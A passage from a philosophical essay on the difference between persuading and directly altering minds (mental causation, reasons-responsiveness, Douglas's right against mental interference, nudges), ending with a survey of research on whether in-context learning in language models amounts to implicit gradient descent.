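Something similar could happen to Marta. The warning might upset her so much that she misses the turning for the bridge and ends up on the longer route. Her neighbour gave her a good reason to take that route, and his words caused her to take it, but she didn't take it for that reason. Shouting "The fridge is closed" in the same alarming tone might have had the same effect. So a process can start with a good reason and end in a fitting belief or action without being persuasion.

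### The exclusion argument

Even if Marta's belief is a brain event that causes her turn, the fact that it is about a bridge may play no part in causing the turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) illustrates the worry with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The sound may have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of its acoustic properties, and any other word sung the same way would have broken it too. Similarly, perhaps Marta turns the wheel because of her brain's electrical and chemical properties, and the content of her belief has no effect.

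Davidson rejected this way of putting the question. He held that an event has the same effects however we describe it. Asking whether it causes them because it is mental or because it is physical is therefore like asking whether it causes them because someone described it in English or in German. His critics accepted that mental events have physical effects, but thought he had not addressed whether the mental features of those events ever make a difference to those effects.

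One of these critics, Jaegwon Kim, developed the best-known argument that they don't, if mental properties are distinct from physical ones. Here is his argument applied to Marta.

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Physical effects do not generally have two separate sufficient causes.
3. The movement of Marta's hands on the wheel is a physical effect, so some physical property of her brain is enough to produce it.
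4. Her believing that the bridge is closed depends on her brain's physical properties but is not itself a physical property.
5. So her believing this has no work left to do.

*Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley, 2002) quotes Kim as saying that the problem doesn't require much "heavy-duty metaphysics" and arises from an ordinary understanding of causes.

The usual case for the first premise is that physicists have explained many physical events without ever needing a separate mental cause. Some philosophers deny this premise, including emergentists, who think that complex systems such as brains can have new causal powers of their own. The case for the second premise is that double causes look like coincidences. Two assassins might shoot the same man at the same instant, but it would be odd if something like that happened whenever anyone moved a hand. The claim that mental properties are not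 physical usually rests on Putnam's point that very different physical states, such as those of humans and octopuses, can underlie the same mental state.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo compares this predicament to a scene in a Ray Bradbury novel. A twelve-year-old boy stands in his grandparents' cupola at dawn and gives orders. Distant windows light up when he points, and alarm clocks ring when he tells his family to wake, but all of it would have happened without him. If Kim's argument is sound and mental properties are not physical, Marta's beliefs have no more influence over her hands than the boy has over the clocks.

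The same reasoning also casts doubt on the causal role of every property that different physical arrangements can share, including those that biologists and geologists cite as causes. Some philosophers conclude that the argument must contain a mistake. Others reply that a familiar causal claim can still be false, and that someone has to explain how such properties could make a difference.

### Yablo's pigeon

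Yablo's best-known reply uses the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo holds that the target's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, and, more strongly, that only its being red caused the peck. "Scarlet" is too specific, because Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red.

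When a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet target, the target's being scarlet is enough to make her peck. By Kim's reasoning, its being red should then play no causal role, which is absurd, since she learned to look for red. So a property that is sufficient for an effect doesn't always exclude other properties from causing it too. In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo explains this by treating the less specific property as a kind of part of the more specific one. Driving home is in this sense part of speeding home, so someone who speeds home also drives home, but makes only one trip.

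Yablo adds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes everything the effect required and nothing more. The exact pattern of activity in Marta's brain is like scarlet, and her belief is like red. If she had heard the news in Spanish, the pattern would have been at least slightly different, but she would still have taken the longer route. Yablo borrows a similar case from W.V. Quine about a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. So many different brain states would count as wanting to get onto that roof that no manageable anatomical description could cover them, even if we knew all about cats, but describing the desire covers them easily.

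The comparison with colours may not hold. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) objects that different shades of red exclude one another, since nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over, whereas the different physical states behind one mental state need not. This is a serious problem for Yablo's account of how mind and brain are related. It is less serious for the lesson about Sophie, which needs only one case where a sufficient cause does not rule out a less specific one. The lesson also doesn't require denying that scarlet caused her to peck, because red can still be a cause if scarlet is one too.

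### Woodward on varying the cause

The philosopher of science James Woodward bases his account of causation on what experimenters do. On his account, one thing causes another if changing the first, without affecting the second by some other route, would change the second. For example, a farmer can test whether a fertiliser works by spreading it on randomly chosen plots and comparing them with the rest. *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (Woodward, 2008) uses this account to examine the exclusion argument.

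Marta's neighbour could run an experiment of this kind over many mornings. If he gives her the same news in a different language, the sounds change a great deal but her route stays the same. If he says "fridge" instead of "bridge", the sounds hardly change, but her belief and her route do. On Woodward's account, the belief is a cause because her route varies with it in this way, and it doesn't also have to exert a force of its own.

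Critics can reply that a fair test changes one thing at a time, so the farmer mustn't also water the fertilised plots. A fair test of Marta's belief would therefore change it while keeping her brain exactly as it was, and her hands would then surely move as before. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, answers that arguments like Kim's rest on mistaken assumptions about what a test should hold fixed. If mental states supervene on physical ones, nobody can change Marta's belief while every physical fact stays the same. Similarly, nobody can change a football team's total score without changing the goals it scored in either half, but that doesn't show that the total had no effect on the result.

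Philosophers who like this approach disagree about the details. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, calls it the right way to answer Kim, but thinks that Woodward, and Christian List and Peter Menzies, who gave similar answers, were sidetracked by the question of how many physical forms one mental state can take. Raatikainen (2018) goes further and argues that Kim's premises don't fit well with *any* systematic theory of causation. Kim's defenders can reply that real causes produce their effects, as one billiard ball moves another, and that when an outcome varies with something, that is at best a sign that the thing produced it.

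### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accept much of the billiard-ball picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say that physical properties have "causal efficacy", while mental properties have only "causal relevance", meaning that they explain effects but do not produce them.

Suppose a sealed glass flask cracks as the water inside it boils. Particular molecules hit the glass hard enough to break it, but the water's temperature made it practically certain that *some* molecules would. The temperature would have explained the crack equally well if different molecules had broken the glass. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation because the temperature, like a computer program, ensures that a suitable process takes place, while other things carry it out.

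On this view, Marta's belief ensures that she is in one of the neural states that will take her along the longer route, whichever language her neighbour used. The belief isn't a further cause of her hand movements alongside her neurons. Someone who knew only her actual neural state could predict her turn, but might not know that the Spanish sentence would also have led to it.

This reply accepts that physical causes are sufficient and that there is no double causing, but it gives up the idea that mental properties produce anything. Some philosophers think this amounts to epiphenomenalism, the view that the mind is a by-product of the brain with no influence on it. They may be right about what moves Marta's hands. But explanatory relevance may be enough to distinguish persuading from pushing, because the meaning of the neighbour's words explains Marta's route, while what the soprano sings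 doesn't explain the broken glass even in this weaker sense.

### Dretske on meaning and learning

What a belief is about seems to depend partly on things outside the believer's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem this raises with Fred Dretske's example of a vending machine, which responds to a coin's physical make-up. A coin is a real quarter only if it came from a United States mint, but the machine can't detect that, so a good counterfeit would work just as well. If neurons likewise respond only to what is physically present in the brain, it is hard to see how the meaning of a brain state could affect what it does.

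Dretske answers by distinguishing the cause that triggers a process from the cause that structured it. A visitor who presses a doorbell triggers the ringing, but the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light because of how an electrician wired it. Dretske grants that a brain state triggers a movement solely through its physical make-up, but he argues that learning gave the state this role because of what the state indicated about the world.

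As a child, Marta heard "bridge" and "puente" when people around her were crossing bridges or pointing at them. The brain states that followed both words came to guide how she dealt with bridges because they reliably occurred when bridges were present. "Fridge" was used for something else, so she learned to respond to it differently. This explains why her brain treats two dissimilar sounds alike and two similar sounds differently, which Yablo's and Woodward's replies take for granted. Similarly, the vending machine's designers made it respond to the physical make-up of quarters because objects with that make-up are almost always quarters.

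The distinction between triggering and structuring causes also applies to the mice with real and artificial memories of cherry blossom. The smell might now trigger the same activity in both groups, but different causes structured their responses.

Critics object that neurons respond only to local physical conditions during learning too, so meaning has no more causal effect then than it does later. Dretske could answer that the wiring still depended on wider facts, since Marta would have learned something else if people had used "puente" for refrigerators. A harder objection to answer is that this learning happened long ago, whereas we normally think that Marta's beliefs make a difference this morning. She may also never have heard before that this particular bridge was closed, so learning what single words indicate can be only part of the explanation.

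One of Yablo's examples suggests how a belief's relation to the world could matter in the present. Suppose he wins a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. He would still have won if the questions had been different, or if the facts about snacks had been different and his beliefs had changed to match. The match between his beliefs and the facts explains the win, and a description of his brain alone would leave it out. In the same way, Marta gets to work partly because her belief about the bridge is true.

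### What a reductive physicalist can keep

Philosophers still disagree about whether causes have to produce their effects, and about whether program explanation gives mental properties enough of a causal role. Reductive physicalists, who think that mental properties are physical properties, can avoid much of this dispute. If Marta's believing that the bridge is closed is itself a physical property of her brain, that physical property can't displace it as a cause. But reductive physicalists then need another way to explain how an octopus, with its very different nervous system, can also be in pain. Some say that "pain" names several similar properties, one for each kind of nervous system, and accept that pain is not a single natural kind.

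Humbach thinks that treating mental states as physical does not remove the difficulty, because they would then result from chains of causes that began outside the person, far back in time, and so could not justify blame. Whatever this implies for criminal law, it does not undermine the distinction between persuading and pushing. Marta's belief about the bridge should have causes outside her, because otherwise the closed bridge could not have affected it.

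A juror's neurons also don't force a verdict on her. *From Neuroscience to Law* warns against confusing the neural states that realise a mental state with external causes of it. If reductive physicalism is true, some of the activity in the juror's brain *is* her weighing of the evidence. It doesn't compete with her weighing the evidence, any more than a runner's leg movements compete with her running.

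A purely physical system can still respond to what matters or fail to. Suppose two pocket calculators both display 56 after someone enters seven times eight. One has done the multiplication, and the other has a fault that makes it show 56 whatever anyone enters. The difference lies entirely in their circuits, but it is real, because they would give different results for six times eight. A reductive physicalist can say the same about Marta and a driver in whom a surgeon has produced the same belief with an electrode. Both take the longer route, and only physical events happen in either brain. But if the bridge had been open, Marta's neighbour would not have reported a closure and she would have driven across, while the other driver would still have taken the longer route.

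## Influence that responds to reasons and influence that does not

Several philosophers think the contrast between Marta and the driver with the electrode better explains what is troubling about many direct interventions than the sensory route or the person's effort does. A process is *reasons-responsive* if its outcome would have differed if the reasons for the resulting belief, desire or choice had been different. The neighbour's warning set off such a process in Marta, but the electrode did not set one off in the other driver.

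### Responsible action and the process behind it

The idea comes from the study of moral responsibility, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed it in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that whether someone is responsible for an action depends on its "mechanism", the kind of process that led to it, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving.

They focus on the process because of a kind of thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose Ruth thinks about an election and votes for a candidate. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a device in her brain that would have made her vote the same way if she had begun to lean towards anyone else. She never does, so the device stays idle. Ruth couldn't have voted differently, but she still seems responsible for her vote, because her own thinking produced it. That thinking was reasons-responsive,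 since without the device, news of a scandal might have changed her mind.

Fischer and Ravizza require less than perfect responsiveness to reasons. Someone who deliberates has to recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand. It would be baffling, for example, if she thought £100 too much for a concert ticket but £200 acceptable. She must also be capable of acting on a good reason to do otherwise, but she may often fail to, so weak-willed people can still qualify. They add that the mechanism that produces her action must be her own, which depends partly on how she came to have it.

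*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* raises a problem for theories of this kind. If Ruth's responsibility depends only on what actually happened, it is odd to settle it by asking what she would have done after a scandal that never broke. The same problem arises for Marta, since the bridge really was closed. A possible answer comes from the two calculators that both display 56. What each would show for six times eight depends on how its circuits work now, just as what Ruth would have done depends on how she was actually thinking. A critic might conclude that only the actual workings matter and that asking about other situations only helps us discover them. Someone who accepts this can still sort influences in the same way.

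### Lucien's mood

Fischer and Ravizza ask when people are responsible for their own actions, whereas Douglas (2024) asks when changing another person's mind wrongs them. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* begins with a clear case of interference, in which one person alters another's mental state by purely physical means, with no mental process along the way.

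Douglas's main example is Lucien, who has become gloomy and won't see a counsellor. While Lucien sleeps, his housemate puts electrodes on his head and passes a small current through the mood centres of his brain. Lucien is much more cheerful for a week, with no side effects. Douglas thinks the housemate wrongs Lucien, and varies the case to find out why.

Loss of control over his mood doesn't seem to explain how Lucien is wronged, because the stimulation still seems wrong if a brain tumour caused his gloom and he could never have altered it. It also seems wrong if a barista caused the gloom by spiking his coffee. His mood was then already someone else's doing, so the wrong doesn't seem to be that the stimulation stops his mood from coming from him. Nor does it seem to be that the housemate disturbs his thinking. In the last version, the barista's drug makes Lucien gloomy only in dreams about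 clouds, which he never remembers, and the current makes those dreams a little less sad. Lucien isn't reasoning about anything at the time, yet Douglas still thinks the housemate wrongs him, at least mildly.

The electrodes also interfere with Lucien's body. To separate the two wrongs, Douglas imagines a current that changes Lucien's brain to a similar extent but doesn't affect his mind. He finds this interference less serious, or at least wrong in a different way, and infers that people have a right against interference with their minds as well as their bodies. The two rights can differ even if a mind can't change unless a brain does. Similarly, the owner of a printed book can object if someone burns it, and the owner of the copyright can object if someone plagiarises the text.

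The dream case relies heavily on a faint reaction. Many readers will be sure that nobody should attach electrodes to a sleeping man, but will have no firm view about the clouds. The first version is more convincing, but it also leaves more explanations open.

Douglas himself thinks the category of purely physical means is too narrow. Suppose the housemate instead plays a sound like the buzz of a lamp that was on when Lucien recently heard good news, and the association makes his dream happier. The sound affects the dream partly through Lucien's own mental associations, but the housemate still seems to be interfering with his mind.

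### The account in *Protecting Minds*

In his book, Douglas argues that the right against mental interference covers some actions that alter a person's mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. The change must also be significant, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026).

Loot boxes can fit this description, as electrodes do, because their prizes can strengthen a player's wish to continue whether or not the game is worth more of her time. In *New Book*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about the argument, Douglas describes a video platform that uses subliminal images to create pleasant associations with products. The associations would presumably form just as well if the products were useless. By the same reasoning, an advertisement that gives a car's true fuel consumption should count as influence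 that responds to reasons, at least if buyers respond to the figure.

In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, Douglas (2026) thinks that how wrong an interference is may depend on how important the altered mental state is. A state can be important because it affects many others, as a belief that the scientific method is reliable does. It can also be important because it matters a great deal to the person who has it, as an attachment to a friend who died long ago may, even if it affects little else. Douglas is unsure whether side effects make an interference worse, such as when someone slips a mood-lifting drug into your coffee and your better mood leads you to take up model trains.

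The book also argues from self-ownership. If people own themselves, they own their minds, and so have a right against interference with them. But ownership doesn't settle what counts as interference, since a good argument changes the listener's mind too. Douglas can treat an argument differently from a drug because the argument appeals to reasons.

### Bypassing and alienation

Many writers describe the problem as *bypassing*, which means changing a person's mental states without engaging their capacity to reason about the change. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with three ways of convincing someone that the Earth is flat. In the first, she hears a person argue for it. In the second, she hears the same words because a device stimulates her auditory cortex. In the third, a device produces the belief without her considering the idea, and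 only this method bypasses her reasoning.

Zohny and colleagues also describe a real experiment in which three people played a game like Tetris together. Two of them told the third whether to rotate a block, using a device that stimulated the visual part of her brain so that she saw a flash of light. Sometimes they sent false signals on purpose, so she had to consider whether to believe them. She could doubt the signals as freely as if her partners had spoken, even though the signals bypassed her eyes.

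Bypassing reasoning and being insensitive to reasons usually go together, but either can occur without the other. A cyclist who sees a lorry swerve towards her feels afraid before she has time to reason, yet she wouldn't have been afraid if the lorry had stayed in its lane. A football fan may spend an hour reasoning about a penalty and reach the verdict he would have reached anyway. The cyclist's fear responds to reasons better than the fan's verdict does, although only the fan reasoned. This supports Douglas's wording.

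Zohny and colleagues think that a neurotechnology threatens a person's "mental integrity" only if it bypasses reasoning in a way that reliably leaves people alienated from their own mental states. By alienation they mean feeling separate from one's thoughts or emotions, often with some distress. They argue that mental integrity would be just another name for autonomy if it didn't involve alienation. Including alienation also lets them describe a loss that a patient agreed to, as when someone with Parkinson's disease accepts stimulation that steadies her hands but makes some of her moods feel foreign.

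The two accounts disagree about Lucien. If he wakes up cheerful and feels like himself, his mental integrity in this sense is probably intact, though Zohny and colleagues could still say that his housemate violated his autonomy. On Douglas's account, he is a central example of mental interference. Alienation is a harm but a poor test of how a mind was changed, because a very effective intervention might leave the person happy with the result, like the man with Parkinson's disease who bought several houses.

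### An invented comparison

An example with invented figures can help separate how often an influence changes people's minds from how well it responds to reasons. Suppose a council wants doubtful residents to believe that a repaired bridge is safe. The evidence is good in one version, where engineers have driven loaded lorries over the bridge and measured how far it bent, and bad in the other, where they only glanced at it from the bank. In each version, the council tries each of four influences on 100 residents.

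| Influence | Change their belief on good evidence | Change their belief on bad evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer's argument | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| An advertisement | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| A pill that makes people more trusting | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| A brain stimulator with a careful operator | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The engineer explains what the tests involved, and most residents notice when the tests were weak. The advertisement shows a family walking across the bridge at sunset and mentions the tests in small print, which a few people read. The pill makes people more likely to believe the council's announcement, regardless of how strong the evidence for it is. When the evidence is good, the pill convinces almost as many people as the engineer's argument does, so a council that counted only the people convinced might think the two methods were much alike.

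Researchers can make related comparisons with real people. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* measured how rhetorical techniques changed people's agreement with true and false statements. Some techniques affected the two differently, and name-calling reduced agreement the most. A statement's truth differs from the quality of the evidence for it, but a similar experiment could vary the evidence.

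When the stimulator is switched on, it makes anyone believe that the bridge is safe. Its operator studies the engineers' report and, being careful but fallible, activates it for 80 of every 100 residents when the evidence is good and 20 of every 100 when it is bad. The argument produces exactly the same results, but few people would say that the operator has persuaded anyone.

### Whose responsiveness counts

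In the stimulator case, only the operator responds to reasons. Every resident whose stimulator came on came to believe that the bridge was safe, whether the evidence was good or bad. If the operator began tossing a coin to decide whether to turn a stimulator on, the residents' beliefs would follow the coin just as reliably.

Lucien's housemate is like the operator. He stimulates Lucien's brain because Lucien is gloomy and might feel better, and he presumably wouldn't have done so if Lucien had been happy. The process that begins with the housemate noticing the gloom therefore responds to a reason for changing Lucien's mood. If that were enough, Douglas's account would excuse his own main example. So the process that has to be sensitive to reasons must include what happens in the recipient. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the person's own supports this conclusion, since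 the operator's judgement isn't the residents' own.

People can respond to reasons without checking everything for themselves. Marta didn't see the bridge herself, and her belief depended on the eyesight and honesty of the neighbour who did. But she would have doubted him if he had often played tricks on her, or if he had told her something absurd about the bridge. A resident with a stimulator has no such defence, because her doubts would not change its effect on her.

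Lying reverses the stimulator case. Suppose a dishonest engineer tells residents that a bridge was thoroughly tested, whether or not it was. The residents listen critically and would reject a weak account, but he never gives one, so he convinces 80 in 100 either way. They respond to the apparent reasons he gives them, but he gives those reasons regardless of the bridge's condition. Beliefs formed from someone else's words follow the facts only if both speaker and listener respond to reasons. This may be why lying to people and stimulating their brains seem wrong in different ways.

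Persuasion also requires the listener to believe something because of the content of what the speaker said. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* defines it this way, which excludes a listener won over by the mere sound of the argument.

### Conditioning, confusion and nudges

Whether an influence responds to reasons is a separate question from whether it is direct. Conditioning, subliminal images and soothing green walls are indirect because they work through training or surroundings, yet their effects don't depend on whether there is good reason for the change. Some direct interventions, meanwhile, help people respond to reasons. A woman with diabetes whose blood sugar has fallen very low may be confused and insist that she is fine. After an injection of glucose, she can understand what happened and decide sensibly whether to go to hospital.

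The glucose would have cleared her head whatever she had reason to believe, but the beliefs she forms afterwards are much more responsive to reasons than those she would have formed without it. In terms of the invented comparison, the engineer's argument might convince 50 in 100 confused residents whether the evidence was good or bad. Once their heads were clear, it might convince 80 if the evidence was good and 20 if it was bad. So the return of clear thinking and the beliefs that follow it need separate assessments. A theory on which the injection was wrong because of how glucose works would be hard to accept, though it might still matter whether the woman had consented to it while she was well.

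*Nudges*, small changes in how someone presents a choice, can have a similar effect. *Nudges in a post-truth world* defends "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. For example, people sometimes hold their views more firmly when they hear unwelcome facts from a source they dislike, so a campaigner might choose a news channel those people will listen to. If this choice removes a prejudice that was blocking good evidence, the resulting belief depends more on the evidence than it would have otherwise. This is so even if choosing the messenger works on a non-rational part of the mind, as critics can object on the grounds that the evidence is equally good whoever reports it.

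Other nudges do not work by giving people reasons. A default is what happens if a person makes no choice, and *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* warns that defaults can lead people to choose quickly without weighing the arguments. Its most serious example is a default of non-resuscitation for elderly patients. If these patients would accept the opposite default just as readily, their choice has little to do with their reasons.

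Defenders of nudging reply in several ways. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* quotes Andreas Schmidt's claim that nudging "can even support" rational agency. For Schmidt, a way of deciding need only "yield accurate results somewhat reliably and not just accidentally", and a quick rule of thumb can do that in the right surroundings. Levy argues that nudges can give people reasons. For instance, a new employee may take a default pension plan as a recommendation, which she would have less reason to follow if she distrusted whoever set it.

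Douglas (2022), in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, argues that if these defences of nudging work, they also cover some interventions in the brain made without the person's consent. Such interventions need not exploit irrational processes, undermine rationality or fail to give reasons. He thinks this challenges both opponents of such interventions and defenders of nudging.

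An example from another of Douglas's articles, *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* (2022), illustrates the challenge. A university cafeteria sprays a safe drug into the air that gives customers who inhale it a mild desire for flavours that vegetables generally have. The article targets a different defence of nudges, that they only replace one influence with another of the same kind. On this defence, some food has to be at eye level, so it may as well be salad. But many things in a cafeteria already affect people's appetites, including airborne chemicals that carry the smell of chips, so the drug might also seem to be only a substitution. Schmidt's defence may apply to the drug too. If vegetables are the better choice, customers who follow their slightly altered appetites will choose well fairly reliably, and they can still decide to have the chips.

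A defender of nudges could accept the spray, give up the defences or find another difference between the spray and the salad. Responsiveness to reasons provides one in some cases but not all. An employee who treats a default as advice would respond if the advice were bad. A customer who takes the salad only because she sees it first would take a doughnut if it were put there instead, and her choice is no more responsive to reasons than that of a customer who has inhaled the drug.

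So responsiveness to reasons can't define the difference between direct and indirect influence, because it misclassifies some surroundings and some training. It explains why the original lists looked sensible, since speech and evidence usually allow people to respond to reasons, and drugs and electric current usually don't. It requires no dualism, as the example of the calculators shows, and it could plainly matter morally whether a person's beliefs depend on the facts. It is therefore more promising as a replacement for the old distinction than as an explanation of it.

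### Degrees, moods and upbringing

The advertisement in the invented comparison is slightly responsive, because five more people in 100 believed it when the evidence was good. No number separates responsive influences from unresponsive ones. The distinction can still be real, like the one between day and night, but much everyday influence falls in between. Douglas says he has no clear intuition about whether deception, threats, rhetoric and the framing of choices count as interference.

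Even clear cases of unresponsive influence may be harmless. Douglas gives the example of wearing perfume on a date, which can make the other person feel attracted without engaging their reasoning. In *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, however, Ratoff (2024) claims that people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons, and that only methods that try to engage someone's rational faculties are fully permissible. This rules out advertising and nudging that give no reasons, and it seems to rule out the perfume too. In *Neurorights in question*, Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024) object that some definitions of mental integrity are so broad that violations are very common, which trivialises the serious ones.

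Douglas's requirement that the change be significant excludes many small cases, such as a pleasant smell in a shop. It doesn't obviously exclude the perfume, since falling for someone can change a life. His definition covers only *some* actions that work through insensitive processes, so he can allow exceptions, but each exception needs a reason. For the perfume, the reason might be that people who go on a date expect each other to try to be attractive.

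Moods are also difficult because it is hard to say what fact would make one correct. Fear of a dog is reasonable if the dog is dangerous, so a process that produces fear can respond to the danger or fail to. Lucien's gloom isn't about anything in particular. The only reasons for or against changing it may be that he would enjoy life more and that he would rather others left him alone. The current doesn't respond to these reasons, but neither do sunshine or a cheerful song. In *Mind invasion*, Stephan and Walter describe how individuals, online services and even nations shape people's emotions for the worse by structuring their surroundings, so a theory can't ignore such influences. But if every unreasoned change of mood counted as interference, people would need a justification for playing music in a kitchen. For moods, it may be more useful to ask about control, that is, how easily the person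 can notice and stop the influence.

Early upbringing raises a similar problem, because a small child learns to trust her parents and not to bite her brother before she can assess reasons for doing either. Zohny and colleagues point out that socialisation makes it impossible to have a mind free of other people's influence, and that nobody should want one. A defender of the reasons test can say that parents are building the capacity to respond to reasons, so they can't wait until the child has it. She can also judge an upbringing by its effect on the child's later thinking, and so distinguish one that leaves the child able to question what she learned from one that makes her feel sick with guilt whenever she doubts it. The same test distinguishes a drug that clears confusion from one that causes it. But it is little help with the many values, such as a love of the sea or of hard work, that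 either child might have acquired differently without being any less rational.

### Persuasion that gives good reasons

An influence can also respond to reasons and still be wrong. A robber who says "your money or your life" gives his victim a strong reason to hand over her purse, and she responds rationally. An estate agent can tell a buyer ten true things about a house and leave out the damp. The buyer weighs everything she hears, but the agent has selected it to lead her to the conclusion he wants.

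Influence can be wrong even when it is completely honest. Zohny and colleagues imagine someone you love sincerely telling you that you are a disappointment. The remark could be devastating and is rarely justified, but you can understand it and judge whether it is fair. Or suppose a journalist stops a juror in the corridor and shows her sound evidence that the judge has excluded. She examines it carefully and changes her mind for good reasons. The journalist has still done wrong, however well he reasoned with her, because jurors are supposed to decide on the evidence both sides can challenge in court.

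## Whether prompting a language model amounts to changing its weights

When Maya remembers that her dentist has moved, the connections between her nerve cells have probably changed. A language model can use the same news from a prompt to answer a question without any change to its weights. Prompting a model therefore seems easier to distinguish from retraining it than talking to a person is from medicating them.

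Several researchers have argued that prompting a language model is closer to changing its weights than it looks, because a prompt's effect on the output can be written as a change of weights. A defender of the argument from physical mediation could use this in a parallel argument.

1. A prompt changes what a model does by changing its activations.
2. Some change of weights would have had the same effect.
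3. So prompting a model is a way of changing its weights, and hence a kind of retraining.

Step 2 is true and surprisingly easy to prove, but the proof also helps to show why step 3 doesn't follow.

### In-context learning and gradient descent

A model can get better at a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains several sentences, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by one without a label. The model will often supply the right label, even if it would have done badly without the examples. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It resembles training in that engineers also give a model labelled examples during training, but training usually works by gradient descent, in which a program measures the model's errors on the examples and then changes each weight slightly to reduce them.

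A small calculation shows why people suspected a deeper connection. Suppose the examples are pairs of numbers, 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, and the task is to predict what goes with 4. Gradient descent might start from the rule "multiply by 0", which predicts 0 every time, so its error on each example equals the right answer. It then multiplies each input by its error and adds the results, which gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 15. With a step size of 0.2, the rule becomes "multiply by 3", and the prediction for 4 is 12.

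An attention layer can reach 12 without forming a rule. Most language models are transformers, and attention is the part of a transformer that lets each piece of text draw on the others. The layer multiplies 4 by each example's input, which gives 4 and 8. It then multiplies these by the answers and adds the results, which gives 4 × 3 + 8 × 6 = 60, and scales the total by 0.2 to get 12. The two methods must agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order.

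Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). They showed how to set the weights of a simplified attention layer so that its output matches one step of gradient descent on linear regression, the problem of fitting a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The simplified layer leaves out softmax, which rescales the attention scores so that they add up to one. They also trained small transformers on regression problems, and training led to the same solution or a very similar one. They expected this to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

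Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues studied the same idea at about the same time in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). Their construction was more complicated and needed several layers for a single step of gradient descent. They found that small transformers behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones behaved more like the standard exact method for solving a regression problem.

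Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to language models. They also left out softmax, rewrote attention to the examples in a prompt as a change of weights, and described in-context learning as "implicit finetuning". To test this, they gave two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, the same examples either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, on six classification tasks. Of the test items that a model got wrong unaided but right after fine-tuning, the smaller model got an average of 86% right with the examples in the prompt, and the larger got 89%. Prompting and fine-tuning also moved the attention layers' outputs in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

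The overlap in correct answers is weaker evidence than it seems. On one task, which was to label sentences as positive or negative, the smaller model with examples in its prompt correctly labelled about 93% of all the sentences and about 92% of those whose labels fine-tuning had corrected. The latter may have been harder than average, but a method that is nearly always right will share most of any other method's correct answers. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the same task only from 70.5% to 73.9%, so the two methods were far from interchangeable.

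### The objections from 2024

Two critiques, first posted in 2023 and published in 2024, raised further doubts. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with untrained models. An untrained model can't learn from examples in its prompt, yet its similarity scores were about as high as a trained model's. High scores therefore can't show that training has taught a model to fine-tune itself. The measure of direction was also flawed. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two large but unrelated random changes could score 0.25 on it, more than either average that Dai and colleagues reported.

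Deutch and colleagues also found a difference in how information travels. During in-context learning, each layer's computation depends only on earlier layers, while in fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on error signals from later layers. They tried a form of gradient descent without these backward signals, and it resembled in-context learning more closely on their corrected measures, though the scores were still low.

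Deutch and colleagues also point out that "gradient descent" had two meanings in this debate. In the work on regression, it means improving a small rule, such as "multiply by 3", that the transformer represents in its activations, while for Dai and colleagues it means improving the language model itself. A transformer could do the first without doing anything like the second.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish what a transformer can do, given suitable weights, from what real language models do. They calculate that in a model the size of LLaMA 7B, von Oswald's construction would require some matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, but the real matrices have far fewer values near zero. The transformers in the regression experiments were also trained throughout on learning regression problems in context, while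 a language model acquires in-context learning from training on ordinary text.

Shen and colleagues also argue that in-context learning differs from gradient descent in its sensitivity to order. If a program averages the errors over all the examples before it changes any weights, the order of the examples makes no difference, but reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's answers a great deal. Deutch and colleagues reply that a program can take the examples one at a time, as Dai's did, and then their order does matter. This answers the argument in principle, but Shen and colleagues also measured two common variants of gradient descent and found that in-context learning was still much more sensitive to order than either.

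Shen and colleagues then gave LLaMA 7B between one and eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the probabilities less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. Part of the difference between prompting and fine-tuning may come from their going through the examples 200 times when fine-tuning, whereas Dai and colleagues went through them once. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

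### A patch that does the work of a prompt

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a different result that avoids many of these problems. It holds for ordinary attention, any prompt, and models with any weights.

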